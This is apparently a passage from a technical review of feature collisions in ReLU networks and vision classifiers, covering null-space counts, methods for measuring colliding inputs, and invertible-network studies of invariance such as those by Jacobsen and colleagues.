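A vision transformer's patches don't overlap, so we can add a null-space vector to any patch without changing the others. A 224 × 224 image has 196 patches, so for DeiT-Tiny the whole-image null space has 196 × 576 = 112,896 dimensions, three quarters of the 150,528 pixel values. For ViT-Base, it has 2,548 if the 13 directions per patch are genuine. How much of an ordinary photograph lies in these dimensions depends on the trained filters.

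The shape of ResNet-50's first layer, by contrast, doesn't force any null space. The layer moves a 7 × 7 window two pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches share most of their pixels. Over the whole image, it maps 150,528 pixel values to 112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 outputs, more than five times the number of inputs.

In their preprint, Ozbulak and colleagues get a null space by counting the unfolded image, instead of the original, as the layer's input. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, describes convolution as copying out every patch ("unfolding"), multiplying by the weights and putting the results back in place. For ResNet-50, the unfolded image has 12,544 × 147 = 1,843,968 entries, because a typical pixel appears in about 12 patches. An input this large does have a null space, but most of the vectors in it give different values to copies of the same pixel,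 which no image can do. According to the PyTorch documentation, unfolding and its counterpart, folding, are not inverses when the patches overlap.

The earlier three-input layer shows how this can fail. Suppose it slides along a row of four pixels, one pixel at a time, so that it sees pixels 1 to 3 and then pixels 2 to 4. A change to the row is invisible only if both triples of changes are multiples of (2, −2, 1). If the first is (2k, −2k, k), the second starts with −2k and k. But in a multiple of (2, −2, 1) the second number is always minus the first, so k = 0, and no nonzero change to the four pixels is invisible. If the layer instead moved three pixels at a time along a row of six, the change (2, −2, 1, 2, −2, 1) would be invisible.

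We can make the same check for ResNet-50, though neither the paper nor its supplement includes this calculation. The paper's formula for a convolutional layer puts the same φ in every patch. If all patches at a stride of 2 are identical, the pattern must repeat every two pixels in both directions, which leaves only 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 free values. To be invisible, the pattern must satisfy one condition for each of the 63 independent filters. We should expect no solution except the zero pattern, unless the filters happen to be related in a special way.

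Ozbulak and colleagues' other suggestion, using different null-space vectors in different patches, doesn't seem to help. A strip of n neighbouring patches contains 42n + 105 pixel values and has to meet 63n conditions. At n = 5 there are 315 of each, so if the conditions are independent, no freedom remains by the fifth patch. Away from the edges, each further patch adds 12 new pixel values and 63 new conditions. AlexNet has a milder version of the same problem, because its window moves four pixels at a time and each further patch adds 48 new values and 64 conditions.

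The count doesn't prove that ResNet-50 has no first-layer null space, because the trained filters' weights can be related in ways that create one. For instance, if each filter's red weights added up to zero, a uniform change in redness wouldn't affect the filters' outputs in the interior of the image. Many edge-detecting filters have red weights that nearly add up to zero, but the sum would have to be exactly zero for all 64 filters.

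It also remains unclear how the patch vectors were turned into images. The supplement gives ResNet's window size, stride and padding, and says that the pictures come from repeating basis vectors, but it doesn't mention overlap. The publication record for Ozbulak and colleagues' paper lists only the paper and the supplement, and the paper has no statement about code. Running the standard ResNet-50 on one of the published image pairs would show whether that pair collides.

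ResNet-50 is still not injective. Its last convolutional stage outputs 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 activations, fewer than the number of pixel values, so the theorem on continuous maps guarantees exact collisions there. But the count casts doubt on whether collisions occur at the first layer, where the search takes place.

### Rounding, clipping and the ResNet-50 measurement

According to the preprint, rounding errors at the first layer are up to about 10⁻⁷ in single precision or 10⁻¹⁵ in double precision, and later layers might enlarge them. The error also grows in proportion to β.

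The maximum of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ mentioned earlier comes from the published version. Ozbulak and colleagues built 84 inputs by repeating each basis vector of ResNet-50's first layer, and plotted the largest output of that layer and of the later blocks. Such a small maximum appears to contradict the overlap calculation. But the values for the later blocks can't be ordinary outputs of a standard ResNet-50, because batch normalisation adds learned constants after each convolution. Even an input that produced exactly zero at the first convolution would normally produce larger numbers in later blocks. The plot may show differences between two runs, outputs of a modified network, or outputs for patches fed in separately. Ozbulak and colleagues don't explain which.

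Image files introduce much larger errors. They store pixel values as whole numbers, so saving x + βφ rounds each value by up to half a level, and the rounded change no longer lies in the null space. Clipping out-of-range values also moves the change out of the null space. The supplement to Ozbulak and colleagues' paper shows images as β doubles repeatedly from 8 into the thousands, and the prediction never changes. If φ has length 1 and pixels run from 0 to 255, β = 8 alters a typical value by less than one level and β = 2,048 by about 170, enough to push many pixels out of range. For a vision transformer, the collision is exact for the array the search returns but generally only approximate for a saved image file.

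### Learned similarity measures

Some measures of image similarity compare a trained network's features instead of pixels. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a popular one, gives 0 for two images with the same features. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is an older measure based only on the squared difference between pixels, and a lower value means a larger difference.

Ozbulak and colleagues made colliding versions of 100 images with increasing β and compared them with the originals using PSNR and LPIPS. PSNR fell as the distortion grew, but the LPIPS score was the same as for identical images, however strong the change. They conclude that relying on network features alone is risky and that simple measures such as PSNR are still useful.

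A measure that compares only colliding features must return 0, so the experiment adds little to the principle, which is right. The practical question is whether someone can find such images for the network a given measure uses. A null-space vector for one network generally isn't one for another. In the supplement, even ResNets with first layers of the same size shared no basis vectors. LPIPS usually runs on AlexNet, VGG-16 or SqueezeNet, and in the survey the last two have no first-layer null space. That leaves AlexNet, where the patches overlap. The paper doesn't name the network used for its LPIPS scores, so the exact zeros are hard to interpret.

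### Explanation maps

An explanation map highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a prediction. If two images collide, a method that uses only later layers must give them the same map. Ozbulak and colleagues illustrate this on ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, which weights each of a chosen layer's feature maps by how strongly the class score responds to it. For an ordinary image and an unrecognisable version that collides with it, they report identical maps at the four later stages and different maps at the first convolution.

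The difference between the two Grad-CAM maps at the first convolution is puzzling. Grad-CAM uses a layer's outputs and the gradient of the class score with respect to those outputs. If the outputs match exactly, the gradients do too, and the maps should be the same there too. Either the implementation used the layer's input, or the outputs didn't match exactly.

The preprint claimed that gradient-based maps would always be the same for colliding images, but the published version says they differ when the method targets the layer of the collision or an earlier one. The supplement uses x² to show why equal outputs don't guarantee equal gradients, since the function equals 4 at both 2 and −2 but has opposite slopes there. That example is a fold, and null-space collisions behave differently. The gradient with respect to the pixels is Wᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the first layer's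 pre-activations. Since x and x + φ have the same pre-activations, they have the same g, so their plain gradient maps are identical even at the pixel level.

Integrated Gradients, another method that the paper mentions, multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline image by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Adding a null-space vector φ to the input changes the pixel differences but not the average gradient, Wᵀḡ, so pixel i's score changes by φᵢ(Wᵀḡ)ᵢ. Over the whole image, these changes add up to (Wφ)·ḡ = 0. The map can still look different, so a person comparing maps might notice a difference that doesn't appear in the network's output.

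### Do wider layers collide more?

Whether collisions can come from a layer's weights alone depends on the ratio of its outputs to its inputs. Chen and colleagues state that a layer's null space contains only zero if the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs and the columns of its weight matrix are independent. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that wider networks are more likely to have colliding features, and they favour compact networks partly for this reason, but their own survey suggests otherwise. Of the four transformers in the survey, DeiT-Tiny has the narrowest first layer, with 576 null dimensions per patch, and ViT-Large has the widest, with none.

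The preprint supported the claim with a lemma that adding a row or a column to the weight matrix can't raise the smallest eigenvalue of WᵀW. This is true for an added input but not for an added unit. Adding a unit with weights w changes the matrix to WᵀW + wwᵀ, whose smallest eigenvalue can rise but can't fall, so extra units can remove null-space directions but can't create any.

The supplement to the published paper replaces that lemma with a result about random matrices. If the weights are independent standard normal numbers, the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the matrix grows. The underlying theorem covers square matrices and, according to the supplement, extends to other shapes. However, it doesn't extend to layers that grow while keeping a fixed ratio of units to inputs above 1. Their smallest eigenvalue is roughly (√N − √d)², which grows with layer size. With 768 inputs and 768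 units, the supplement's formula gives a typical value of about 0.0004, but with 1,024 units the value is about 18.

A random square matrix is invertible with probability 1, so even its small eigenvalues aren't zero. In the square case, the result therefore suggests approximate collisions along a few directions, not exact ones. The supplement says only that approximate collisions become more likely. Widening every layer by the same factor can enlarge the null space of a layer that already has fewer outputs than inputs, but it doesn't create one in a layer with enough independent outputs.

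### Null-space size and adversarial risk

In 2022, Ozbulak and colleagues suggested that null-space counts might serve as a benchmark for how vulnerable a model is to adversarial examples. The 2026 paper still lists a large-scale test of this idea as future work.

There is some reason to doubt that a null space makes a network more vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples. Those examples need a direction in which a small step changes the output a lot, and a step within the null space doesn't change it at all. A network can be stable or fragile in its other directions whether it has many null-space directions or none.

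The closest thing to evidence is the supplement's comparison of ordinary models with versions trained to resist adversarial perturbations. The first layer has 84 null dimensions in the ordinary ResNet-50 and 83 in each of three resistant versions. In ResNet-18, the count falls from 90 to 83 or 84. VGG-16 has none in the first layer either way, and its total over all layers is slightly higher in the resistant version, at 54,549 against 53,357. These are only a few models, and the supplement doesn't report how robust each one is. But training aimed at adversarial examples barely changed the counts, which is some evidence against using them to measure adversarial risk.

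## How can collisions be measured in a trained network?

For one input and one layer, we can measure the colliding set exactly with linear algebra and linear programming. For several layers, we can find which small changes to an image leave the features unchanged. Finding every distant collision takes too long in all but very small networks, so researchers bound the set of colliding inputs or sample from it. Measuring approximate collisions also requires choosing a tolerance, and this choice can make collisions look common or rare.

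### One input at the first layer

We first run the network on the target t and collect the rows of the active units in the matrix W₊. The rank of W₊ is the number of independent equations that a colliding input must satisfy, so the solutions form a space of dimension d − rank(W₊). Subtracting the number of active units, N+, instead would give too low a figure if some active rows depend on others. On a computer, the rank depends on the cut-off below which we treat singular values as zero, so a reported dimension should include that cut-off.

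Linear programming can show how far the input can move, which the dimension doesn't. It maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities, and the conditions for a collision at the first layer have this form. For each pixel, we find the lowest and highest values it can take while the whole image still collides with t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This takes two programs per pixel, or 1,568 for a 784-pixel image.

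A similar test shows whether the set would be bounded without the pixel limits. The set would be unbounded exactly when some nonzero direction v satisfies W₊v = 0 and W₋v ≤ 0, because we could then move along v forever without changing an active unit's output or switching on an inactive unit.

The table applies these measurements to the three-unit layer with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with no limits on the inputs.

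| Target | Rank of active rows | d − rank | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 only | 1 only |
| (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 only | −2 to 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 only | 0 only |

At (0, 0), the rank leaves two dimensions free, but linear programming correctly shows that the input can't move at all. At (−1, −1), each coordinate can vary by 2, but only if the other changes by the opposite amount, so that x₁ + x₂ stays at −2. The colliding set is only one diagonal of the square formed by these ranges. Ranges for separate pixels can therefore greatly overstate how much an image can change as a whole.

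For the target (2, −1), any direction that leaves the active unit unchanged is of the form (0, v₂). The inactive units require v₂ ≤ 0 and −v₂ ≤ 0, so v₂ = 0 and the set is bounded. If inputs had to lie between −1 and 3, x₂ could vary only from −1 to 0. Without the third unit and the input limits, the direction (0, −1) would satisfy the conditions, which matches the unbounded ray found earlier.

### Single points, bounded sets and unbounded sets

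*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* turns the boundedness test into a general condition. It calls a set of rows omnidirectional if every nonzero direction gives at least one row a positive response. Equivalently, the origin lies strictly inside the convex hull of the rows, the smallest convex set that contains them.

The condition applies this idea to the inactive rows, but only along the directions that the active units leave free. Let k = d − rank(W₊), and write each inactive row in k coordinates that describe the null space of W₊. There are three possible results:

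- The colliding set is a single point if k = 0. It is also a single point if the boundaries of some inactive units all meet at one point and the rows of those units are omnidirectional.
- The set is bounded if and only if the inactive rows are omnidirectional in these coordinates.
- Otherwise, the set is unbounded.

For the target (2, −1), k = 1 and the two inactive rows become the numbers 1 and −1. Zero lies between them, so the set is bounded. In general, a linear program can look for non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted average of the rows zero. Here the weights are ½ and ½. (The method assumes that the origin doesn't lie exactly on the edge of the convex hull.)

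It takes at least k + 1 rows to surround the origin in k dimensions. A bounded set with k > 0 therefore needs at least d − rank(W₊) + 1 inactive units. There are also at least rank(W₊) active units, so the layer must have more than d units in total. If a layer has no more units than inputs, each of its colliding sets is either unbounded or a single point until we impose pixel limits.

To see which cases occur in practice, the team trained an MNIST network with hidden layers of 3,500 and 784 units. They chose 3,500 so that a typical image would activate roughly 784 first-layer units, matching the number of pixels. For test images with at least 784 active units, they assumed that the active rows determined the image completely. Between 723 and 784 active units, some colliding sets were bounded and others unbounded, while below 723 all were unbounded.

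In the band from 723 to 784, a set is bounded only if its inactive rows, of which there are at least 2,716, surround the origin in about 61 dimensions or fewer. By Cover's result, rows in random directions would almost always do this, so random weights would almost always give bounded sets. The unbounded sets suggest that the trained rows lean towards one side, which would also explain why fewer than a quarter of the units are active.

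For real images, the size of a colliding set is more useful to measure than whether it is bounded, because limits on pixel values make every such set bounded. In the team's first experiments, the sets that were bounded even without these limits allowed only imperceptible changes to the image.

They used a different network, with ten hidden layers of 100 units, for the earlier example of a "3" altered to look like a "6" and a "4" without changing its first-layer features. They searched the MNIST test set for images with the fewest active units in the first layer, because these leave the most freedom to change the input. They then took an image c from another class and solved a linear program to find the input x that maximises c·x, subject to the collision conditions and the pixel limits.

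The altered images are strong evidence that large changes are possible, but they are favourable examples. A layer with 100 units and 784 inputs has a null space of at least 684 dimensions even without ReLU. The program's objective also increases with brightness where c is bright but has no penalty for brightness elsewhere, so parts of the original digit can remain. Minimising the distance between x and c would give the colliding image closest to c. This is a quadratic program with the same linear conditions, and standard solvers can handle it too.

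### Exact and near invariances in deeper layers

Within one linear region, a small change v to the image changes the features at layer k by Jv. Here J is the product of the weight matrices, with a mask Dᵢ that sets the rows of layer i's inactive units to zero:

J = DₖWₖ … D₂W₂D₁W₁.

The null space of J contains the directions in which a small enough step leaves the features exactly the same, except when an inactive unit's pre-activation is exactly zero. The rank of J can't exceed the smallest number of active units in any of the k layers. If an MNIST image activates 128 units in one layer and 100 in the next, the null space for the second of those layers has at least 684 dimensions out of 784 at that image.

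The singular values of the Jacobian J also identify approximate collisions. Each singular value σ corresponds to an input direction, and a step of length s in that direction changes the features by σs. The features are therefore exactly invariant along the direction when σ is zero and nearly invariant when it is small.

Suppose a layer has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) and zero biases. Its rank is 2, so an input that activates both units collides with no other input. But its singular values are about 1.41 and 0.007, and the small one means that some large changes to the input barely change the activations, which the rank doesn't show. For example, moving the input from (2, 1) to (2, 11) changes the activations only from (2, 2.01) to (2, 2.11).

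These values apply only until a unit switches on or off. If a unit's pre-activation is z and changes at a rate r as we move, the unit switches after a distance of −z/r, provided that this is positive. The calculation holds up to the smallest such distance. For the target (2, −1) in the three-unit layer, moving straight down raises the third unit's pre-activation from −1 at a rate of 1, so it reaches zero after a distance of 1, at the end of the colliding segment. In a deep network, the collision may continue beyond that point, but we have to compute J again to find out.

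*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* reports singular values for two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images. The networks had no pooling, shortcuts or batch normalisation. The team calculated J by backpropagation and took medians over 50 test images.

In the wider network, the largest singular values grew over the first five layers while the small ones shrank considerably, so the features there became more sensitive in some directions and less sensitive in others. The sixth layer had far fewer nonzero singular values because it reduced the image size and ReLU removed more rows. ReLU lowered the singular values only slightly in the two layers where the team measured its effect separately, but the effect was stronger in an early layer of the narrower network.

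The narrower network also shows that the condition number can be misleading on its own. This number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest nonzero one, and a low value usually means that we can recover the input reliably. The network's fifth layer had a lower condition number because its smallest singular values had become exactly zero and dropped out of the ratio. The features were steadier in the remaining directions, but the network was insensitive to more directions. We therefore need to report the number of zero singular values as well as the condition number.

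### Searching from region to region

A search within one linear region can't find folds, such as the collision between 3 and −3 in the absolute-value network. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to visit the other regions. The algorithm starts from the region that contains the input, flips the state of one unit at a time, and uses a linear program to check whether any input has the new pattern. If so, it adds the new region to a queue and later examines that region's neighbours in the same way. With several hidden layers, it visits the regions of the first layer and then the smaller regions inside each of them.

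Xu and colleagues use this traversal to check properties such as robustness. We could adapt it to find collisions by testing whether each region contains an input that satisfies both the inequalities defining the region and the conditions for matching the target's features. In the absolute-value network, the search would start at 3, cross to the negative numbers and find −3.

The number of regions makes this difficult. In Xu and colleagues' two-dimensional example, a single layer of 20 units divides a square into 91 regions. But if a layer has no more units than inputs and the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent, every pattern of active and inactive units occurs for some input. The 256-unit first layer of the MNIST network would then have 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, regions over unrestricted inputs.

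Restricting the search to a small box around an image helps because the algorithm can skip any unit that keeps the same state throughout the box. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the number of remaining units. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe listing every region as generally infeasible even for small networks. They explore outwards from an input only until they reach a region with the class they want to compare. A local search like this can prove that a collision exists, but if it finds none, there may still be one farther away.

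A mixed-integer program can search across regions without listing them. Cui, Bertalan and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Invertibility in Neural Networks via Mixed-Integer Programming*, look for the two inputs farthest apart within a given distance of a centre point that produce the same output. They give each ReLU unit a variable τ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's pre-activation z always lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its activation a must satisfy

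a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ z − l(1 − τ) and a ≤ uτ.

These conditions force a = z when τ = 1 and a = 0 when τ = 0. The solver can rule out large groups of patterns by showing that none of them allows a pair farther apart than the best found so far. If the greatest distance is zero, the network is injective on that part of the input space. If one of the two inputs is fixed, the solver instead finds the farthest input that collides with it.

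In a random network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of 10 units, Cui and colleagues found that no two inputs within 0.322 of −1 had the same output. No other input within 0.553 of −1 had the same output as −1. The second distance is larger because it concerns only collisions with −1, not collisions between every pair of nearby inputs.

The program needs 2(d + n) zero-or-one variables, where n is the total number of hidden units, and the solution time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. The MNIST network with two layers of 256 units needs 2,592. If the program maximises the largest difference in any single pixel, one pixel that can change freely from black to white is enough to reach the highest possible distance. Summing the differences over all pixels would be more informative, and the problem would remain a mixed-integer linear program.

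### Bounding the inputs that lead to an output

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the set of inputs that lead to a range of outputs, such as all inputs that the network assigns to a particular class. Computing this set exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Recent methods therefore use approximate or probabilistic descriptions, according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026).

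*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a method for calculating inner and outer bounds on the set of inputs whose output meets a given requirement. PREMAP2 starts with a box of possible inputs. Wherever a unit could be either active or inactive in that box, the method replaces ReLU with one straight line below it and one above it. Combining these lines across the network gives linear lower and upper bounds on the output. An input certainly belongs to the set if its lower bound meets the requirement, and certainly doesn't if its upper bound fails to. PREMAP2 then splits the box by whether one uncertain unit is active or inactive, so that unit no longer needs approximating in either part, and repeats the process.

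Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on 32 × 32 pixel images in which only a rectangular patch could vary. The largest patches were 6 × 6 pixels, or 108 of the image's 3,072 colour values. With a limit of 10 minutes, PREMAP2 finished about three times as many non-trivial cases as its predecessor. This is progress, but it is still far from bounding a set in which every pixel can change.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, accept a small risk of error in exchange for speed. They sample inputs, record which ones give the required output, and train randomised decision trees to separate them from the rest. The trees divide the input space into boxes. If a box seems to contain only inputs that give the required output, the method draws n = ln δ / ln R new samples from it and keeps the box if all of them give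 that output. With confidence 1 − δ, at least a share R of the box then gives the required output. For 99% confidence that at least 99% of a box does so, the method needs 459 samples.

Neither method measures feature collisions directly. An exact collision requires the features to equal one particular list of numbers, and the set of inputs that produce that list usually has no volume. For the target (−1, −1), the colliding set is a slanted line segment, so no box of positive width fits inside it. We would have to allow each feature to differ by a small tolerance, and even then random samples would rarely match. If a random image had an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each of 128 active units, only one image in 10¹²⁸ would match them all. A more promising approach might be to start from a known collision and bound the region around it.

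*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) presents a model designed so that its sets of equivalent inputs have a simple form. Inverting each of its transformations requires finding only a single radius. This design could help someone building a new model, but it can't be used to measure collisions in an existing classifier.

### Tolerance, distance and baseline

An approximate collision is meaningful only if we know how close the features are, how different the inputs are, and what we are comparing these distances with.

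The tolerance for counting two inputs as a collision should be relative to the distances between natural images in the same layer, because absolute feature distances depend on how the weights are scaled. Doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights doubles all distances between the first layer's activations but leaves the logits unchanged. The smallest distance between natural images, which Shafahi and colleagues used, is a strict standard, but it shrinks as the dataset grows and is almost zero if the data contain near-duplicates. The median distance between images of the same class is more stable but much looser. It would be best to report both, along with the change in the logits.

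The way we combine the differences between units into one distance also matters. If one unit out of 4,096 differs by 10 and the rest match, the root-mean-square difference is only 0.16. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes, so it treats the activations (2, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) as identical, although they don't collide.

**Distance between inputs.** Very different changes to an image can produce nearly the same Euclidean distance. On an MNIST image, changing all 784 pixels by 0.05 gives a distance of 1.40, and turning two black pixels white gives 1.41. Also reporting the largest change to any pixel would separate these cases, though neither number measures whether a person would label the images differently. Reports should also state which images are being compared. Li and colleagues' figure of 13%, for example, comes from comparing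 colliding images with one another, not with the target. These measurements should use the final image, after clipping and rounding.

**Baseline.** Comparing colliding images with random pairs from the dataset shows whether their distance is large, but not whether the network is unusually insensitive to the change. For that, we can add random noise of the same length to the target and measure how far the features move. Within a linear region, a random step of length s changes the features by a root-mean-square distance of

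s√((σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/d).

In the example with rows (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), random steps of length s change the features by a root-mean-square distance of almost exactly s. A step of the same length in the least sensitive direction changes them by 0.007s, about 140 times less. The collision would be unremarkable if random noise of the same size also barely changed the features.

An untrained network of the same shape is another useful baseline because it shows how much of the insensitivity comes from the architecture. For collisions found by a search, the report should also include the success rate over random pairs of images.

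### Do ordinary images collide?

Most evidence about collisions comes from images altered or synthesised to produce them. Exact collisions between two unaltered photographs should be very rare unless few units are active, because every active unit must have the same value for both. Shafahi and colleagues' experiment supports this on a small scale, since no two of their training images had features separated by a distance of less than 3.

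We can also count the images whose active rows span the input space, since these have no exact collisions at the first layer. Haider and colleagues track the share of test inputs that meet a similar spanning condition, but in random layers with 3 or 30 inputs rather than in trained classifiers. They suggest sampling from the data distribution to adapt such checks to a particular dataset. The share is always zero for a layer with fewer units than pixels, so this measure is informative only for wide layers.

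Approximate collisions between natural images are easier to count. For each test image, we can find the image from another class with the closest features and compare that distance with typical distances within a class. The 10,000 MNIST test images form about 50 million pairs, a manageable number. Doubling the number of images roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so a larger dataset will contain more close matches even if the network is the same. Plotting all the distances would be safer than counting the pairs that fall within a single tolerance.

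Misclassified images need to be analyzed separately. Li and colleagues' MNIST network misclassifies about 336 test images, and some of these probably have features close to those of images in the predicted class. Close matches between correctly classified images from different classes would be more surprising, because the network would have to give different answers for nearly identical features.

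## What do collisions reveal about a classifier's invariances?

A collision at a layer proves that no later layer can use the difference between the two inputs, but not that the difference matters to the task or that the network will ever receive both inputs in use. To call a collision a fault, we need evidence of both from outside the network, usually from people who label the images.

### What follows from one collision

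A collision between two inputs doesn't show that a layer is insensitive to the same change from other starting inputs. In the three-unit layer from earlier sections, moving the input from (2, −1) to (2, −2) leaves the activations at (2, 0, 0), but the same downward move from (2, 1) to (2, 0) changes them from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0). Only changes in the null space of the weight matrix leave a layer's activations the same for every starting input.

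A collision doesn't explain why the network made its prediction. If an altered picture of a church collides with a picture of a cleaver, we still don't know which of their shared features led the network to predict "cleaver".

### Harmless and harmful invariances

Jacobsen and colleagues use a simple task to separate useful invariances from harmful ones. Each input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, and the classifier must identify which sphere. Rotating the point around the centre never changes the right answer, but moving it to the other sphere does. An ideal classifier uses only the point's distance from the centre. It therefore gives all points on a sphere the same output, which produces an enormous number of collisions, all of them harmless.

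A slightly different classifier ignores the last coordinate when it measures the distance. Jacobsen and colleagues checked that such a classifier can reach perfect accuracy. Suppose the radii are 1 and 10, the points have 100 coordinates, and the classifier puts its boundary at 5.5. It misclassifies a point on the outer sphere only if the last coordinate is beyond ±8.35, which has a probability below one in 10²⁵ for a random point. Yet we can move any point from the inner sphere to the outer sphere by increasing its last coordinate, without changing the output.

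Both classifiers have perfect test scores and vast numbers of collisions, so we can't tell from accuracy or the number of collisions which one has the fault. We have to check whether the correct label changes among inputs that the classifier treats alike. It changed in the previous section's example, where a 3 altered to look like a 6 kept its original first-layer features.

### Keeping the logits and exchanging everything else

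In an ordinary network, each member of a colliding set takes a separate search to find. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this by running backwards the invertible network described in the first section. That network has d inputs and d outputs. C of the outputs, written z_s, serve as logits, and the classifier ignores the other d − C, written z_n. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, z_s has 10 entries and z_n has 774.

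To make a collision from two images A and B, they run both through the network, take z_s from A and z_n from B, and run the combination backwards:

x′ = F⁻¹(z_s(A), z_n(B)).

The new image, x′, has exactly A's logits, but it looked like B on both MNIST and ImageNet. If the logits captured everything that defines the class, x′ would have shown A's digit or object, perhaps in the style of B.

The style is expected to come from B, because ten numbers can't determine the appearance of 784 pixels. But the class also comes from B, which is a failure. To confirm this, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on z_n alone. Its error on MNIST test images was 0.34%, compared with 0.39% for the network's own logits, so the digit could be predicted at least as accurately from the numbers the network ignores as from the ones it uses.

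The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7% but higher than ResNet-50's 24.7%. A network can therefore reach ordinary accuracy even if it preserves every difference between its inputs to the end and doesn't use most of them to classify.

The constructed images are also unusual in a way that a person can't see. They would follow the same distribution as real images if z_s and z_n were statistically independent, but in real images both predict the class, so they nearly always agree. The construction makes them disagree, so good test accuracy is no evidence about how the network handles such images.

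Jacobsen and colleagues also attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. Starting from various images, they used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to match all 1,000 logits to those of another image, and they reported the same failure. This shows that the problem isn't limited to invertible networks. The attack is weaker evidence of insensitivity, though, because the starting image may need only a faint change to match the other image's logits. The result would then also be an ordinary adversarial example relative to the starting image.

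### Why training leaves clues unused

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. Their explanation uses mutual information, written I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces our uncertainty about the label y. An invertible network loses nothing, so the information that the image x carries about the label splits into two parts:

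I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the information z_n adds about y once we know z_s. Cross-entropy training increases I(y; z_s). If the logits predict the label perfectly, the last term is zero. But z_n can still predict the label perfectly by itself, because z_s and z_n can contain different clues to the same class. Using a second clue doesn't lower the loss when one is enough.

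Their two versions of shiftMNIST illustrate this. In the first, every training digit has an extra pixel at the left edge whose position reveals the class, so a network can get every training label right while ignoring the digit's shape. The test images lack this pixel. In the second, each class has its own kind of background texture during training, but the test images pair digits and textures at random.

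### A loss that removes clues from the unused numbers

The proposed remedy, called independence cross-entropy, trains a second classifier to predict the label from z_n and trains the network to make it fail. If p is the probability that the network gives the correct class and q is the probability from the second classifier, the loss for one image is

−log p(y | z_s) + log q(y | z_n).

The network minimises this expression and the second classifier maximises it. Class information that stays in z_n raises the network's loss, so training favours moving it into the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a term that encourages independence between z_s and z_n.

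They prove that this works under three assumptions: training removes all class information from z_n, the change in the data doesn't put any back, and knowing z_n doesn't make z_s more informative. For the changed data, we then have

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n) = I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s) ≤ I(y; x).

The first and last terms are equal, so every term between them is equal too, and the logits contain all the remaining class information. (The theorem as printed equates this with the information in the original data. The proof gives the version above, which is more plausible because changing the data can destroy clues altogether.) The result doesn't guarantee that the classifier will map the logits to the correct class after the change.

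The table compares the two losses on the same invertible architecture.

| Test | Error with cross-entropy | Error with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, predicting from the logits | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| MNIST, predicting from the unused numbers | 0.34% | 27.70% |
| shiftMNIST, class pixel removed | 57.09% | 34.73% |
| shiftMNIST, textures shuffled | 73.71% | 59.99% |

The improvement is real but partial. Random guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90%, so an error of 27.70% means the unused numbers still contain a lot of information about the class, and the theorem's first assumption doesn't hold. An error of 34.73% is also very high for digits whose shapes are intact. The paper's headline improvements of about 38 and 28 percentage points are larger because they compare the new loss with a ResNet trained on cross-entropy.

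The new loss is meant to change how colliding inputs differ. It doesn't reduce the number of collisions, since 774 numbers remain free to vary for each set of logits. When Jacobsen and colleagues held the logits fixed and gradually exchanged z_n in the retrained network, their example digits changed in style but remained the same digits. They tested the loss only on MNIST and its variants, and it needs an invertible network because the second classifier must receive everything that the logits leave out.

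### Moving towards another image at constant confidence

Balasubramanian and colleagues developed a search for ordinary networks called Level Set Traversal. It starts from a source image, such as the goose mentioned earlier, and moves towards a target image of another class while the network's confidence in "goose" stays nearly constant. Let g be the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the source class with respect to the pixels. Each step works as follows:

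1. Subtract the current image from the target to get the difference Δ.
2. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ − (g·Δ/‖g‖²)g. A small enough move in this direction barely changes the confidence.
3. Move a fixed fraction of the way in this direction.
4. Take a small step against g, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, to recover any lost confidence.

The search stops after a set number of steps, or earlier if the confidence falls too far below its starting value.

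A linear example shows why the search can get so close to the target. If the confidence depended only on a weighted sum w·x, the search would end at the image nearest to the target that had the source's value of w·x. That image would differ from the target only along w. An ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so if the difference between the source and target were randomly oriented, the part along w would typically be about 1/388 of its length. The search could remove the rest of the difference without changing the confidence.

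A real network isn't linear, but each logit of a ReLU network has a constant gradient within a linear region. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that for a path through n regions, the directions perpendicular to all n gradients typically form a (d − n)-dimensional space. Many such directions remain as long as n is much smaller than d.

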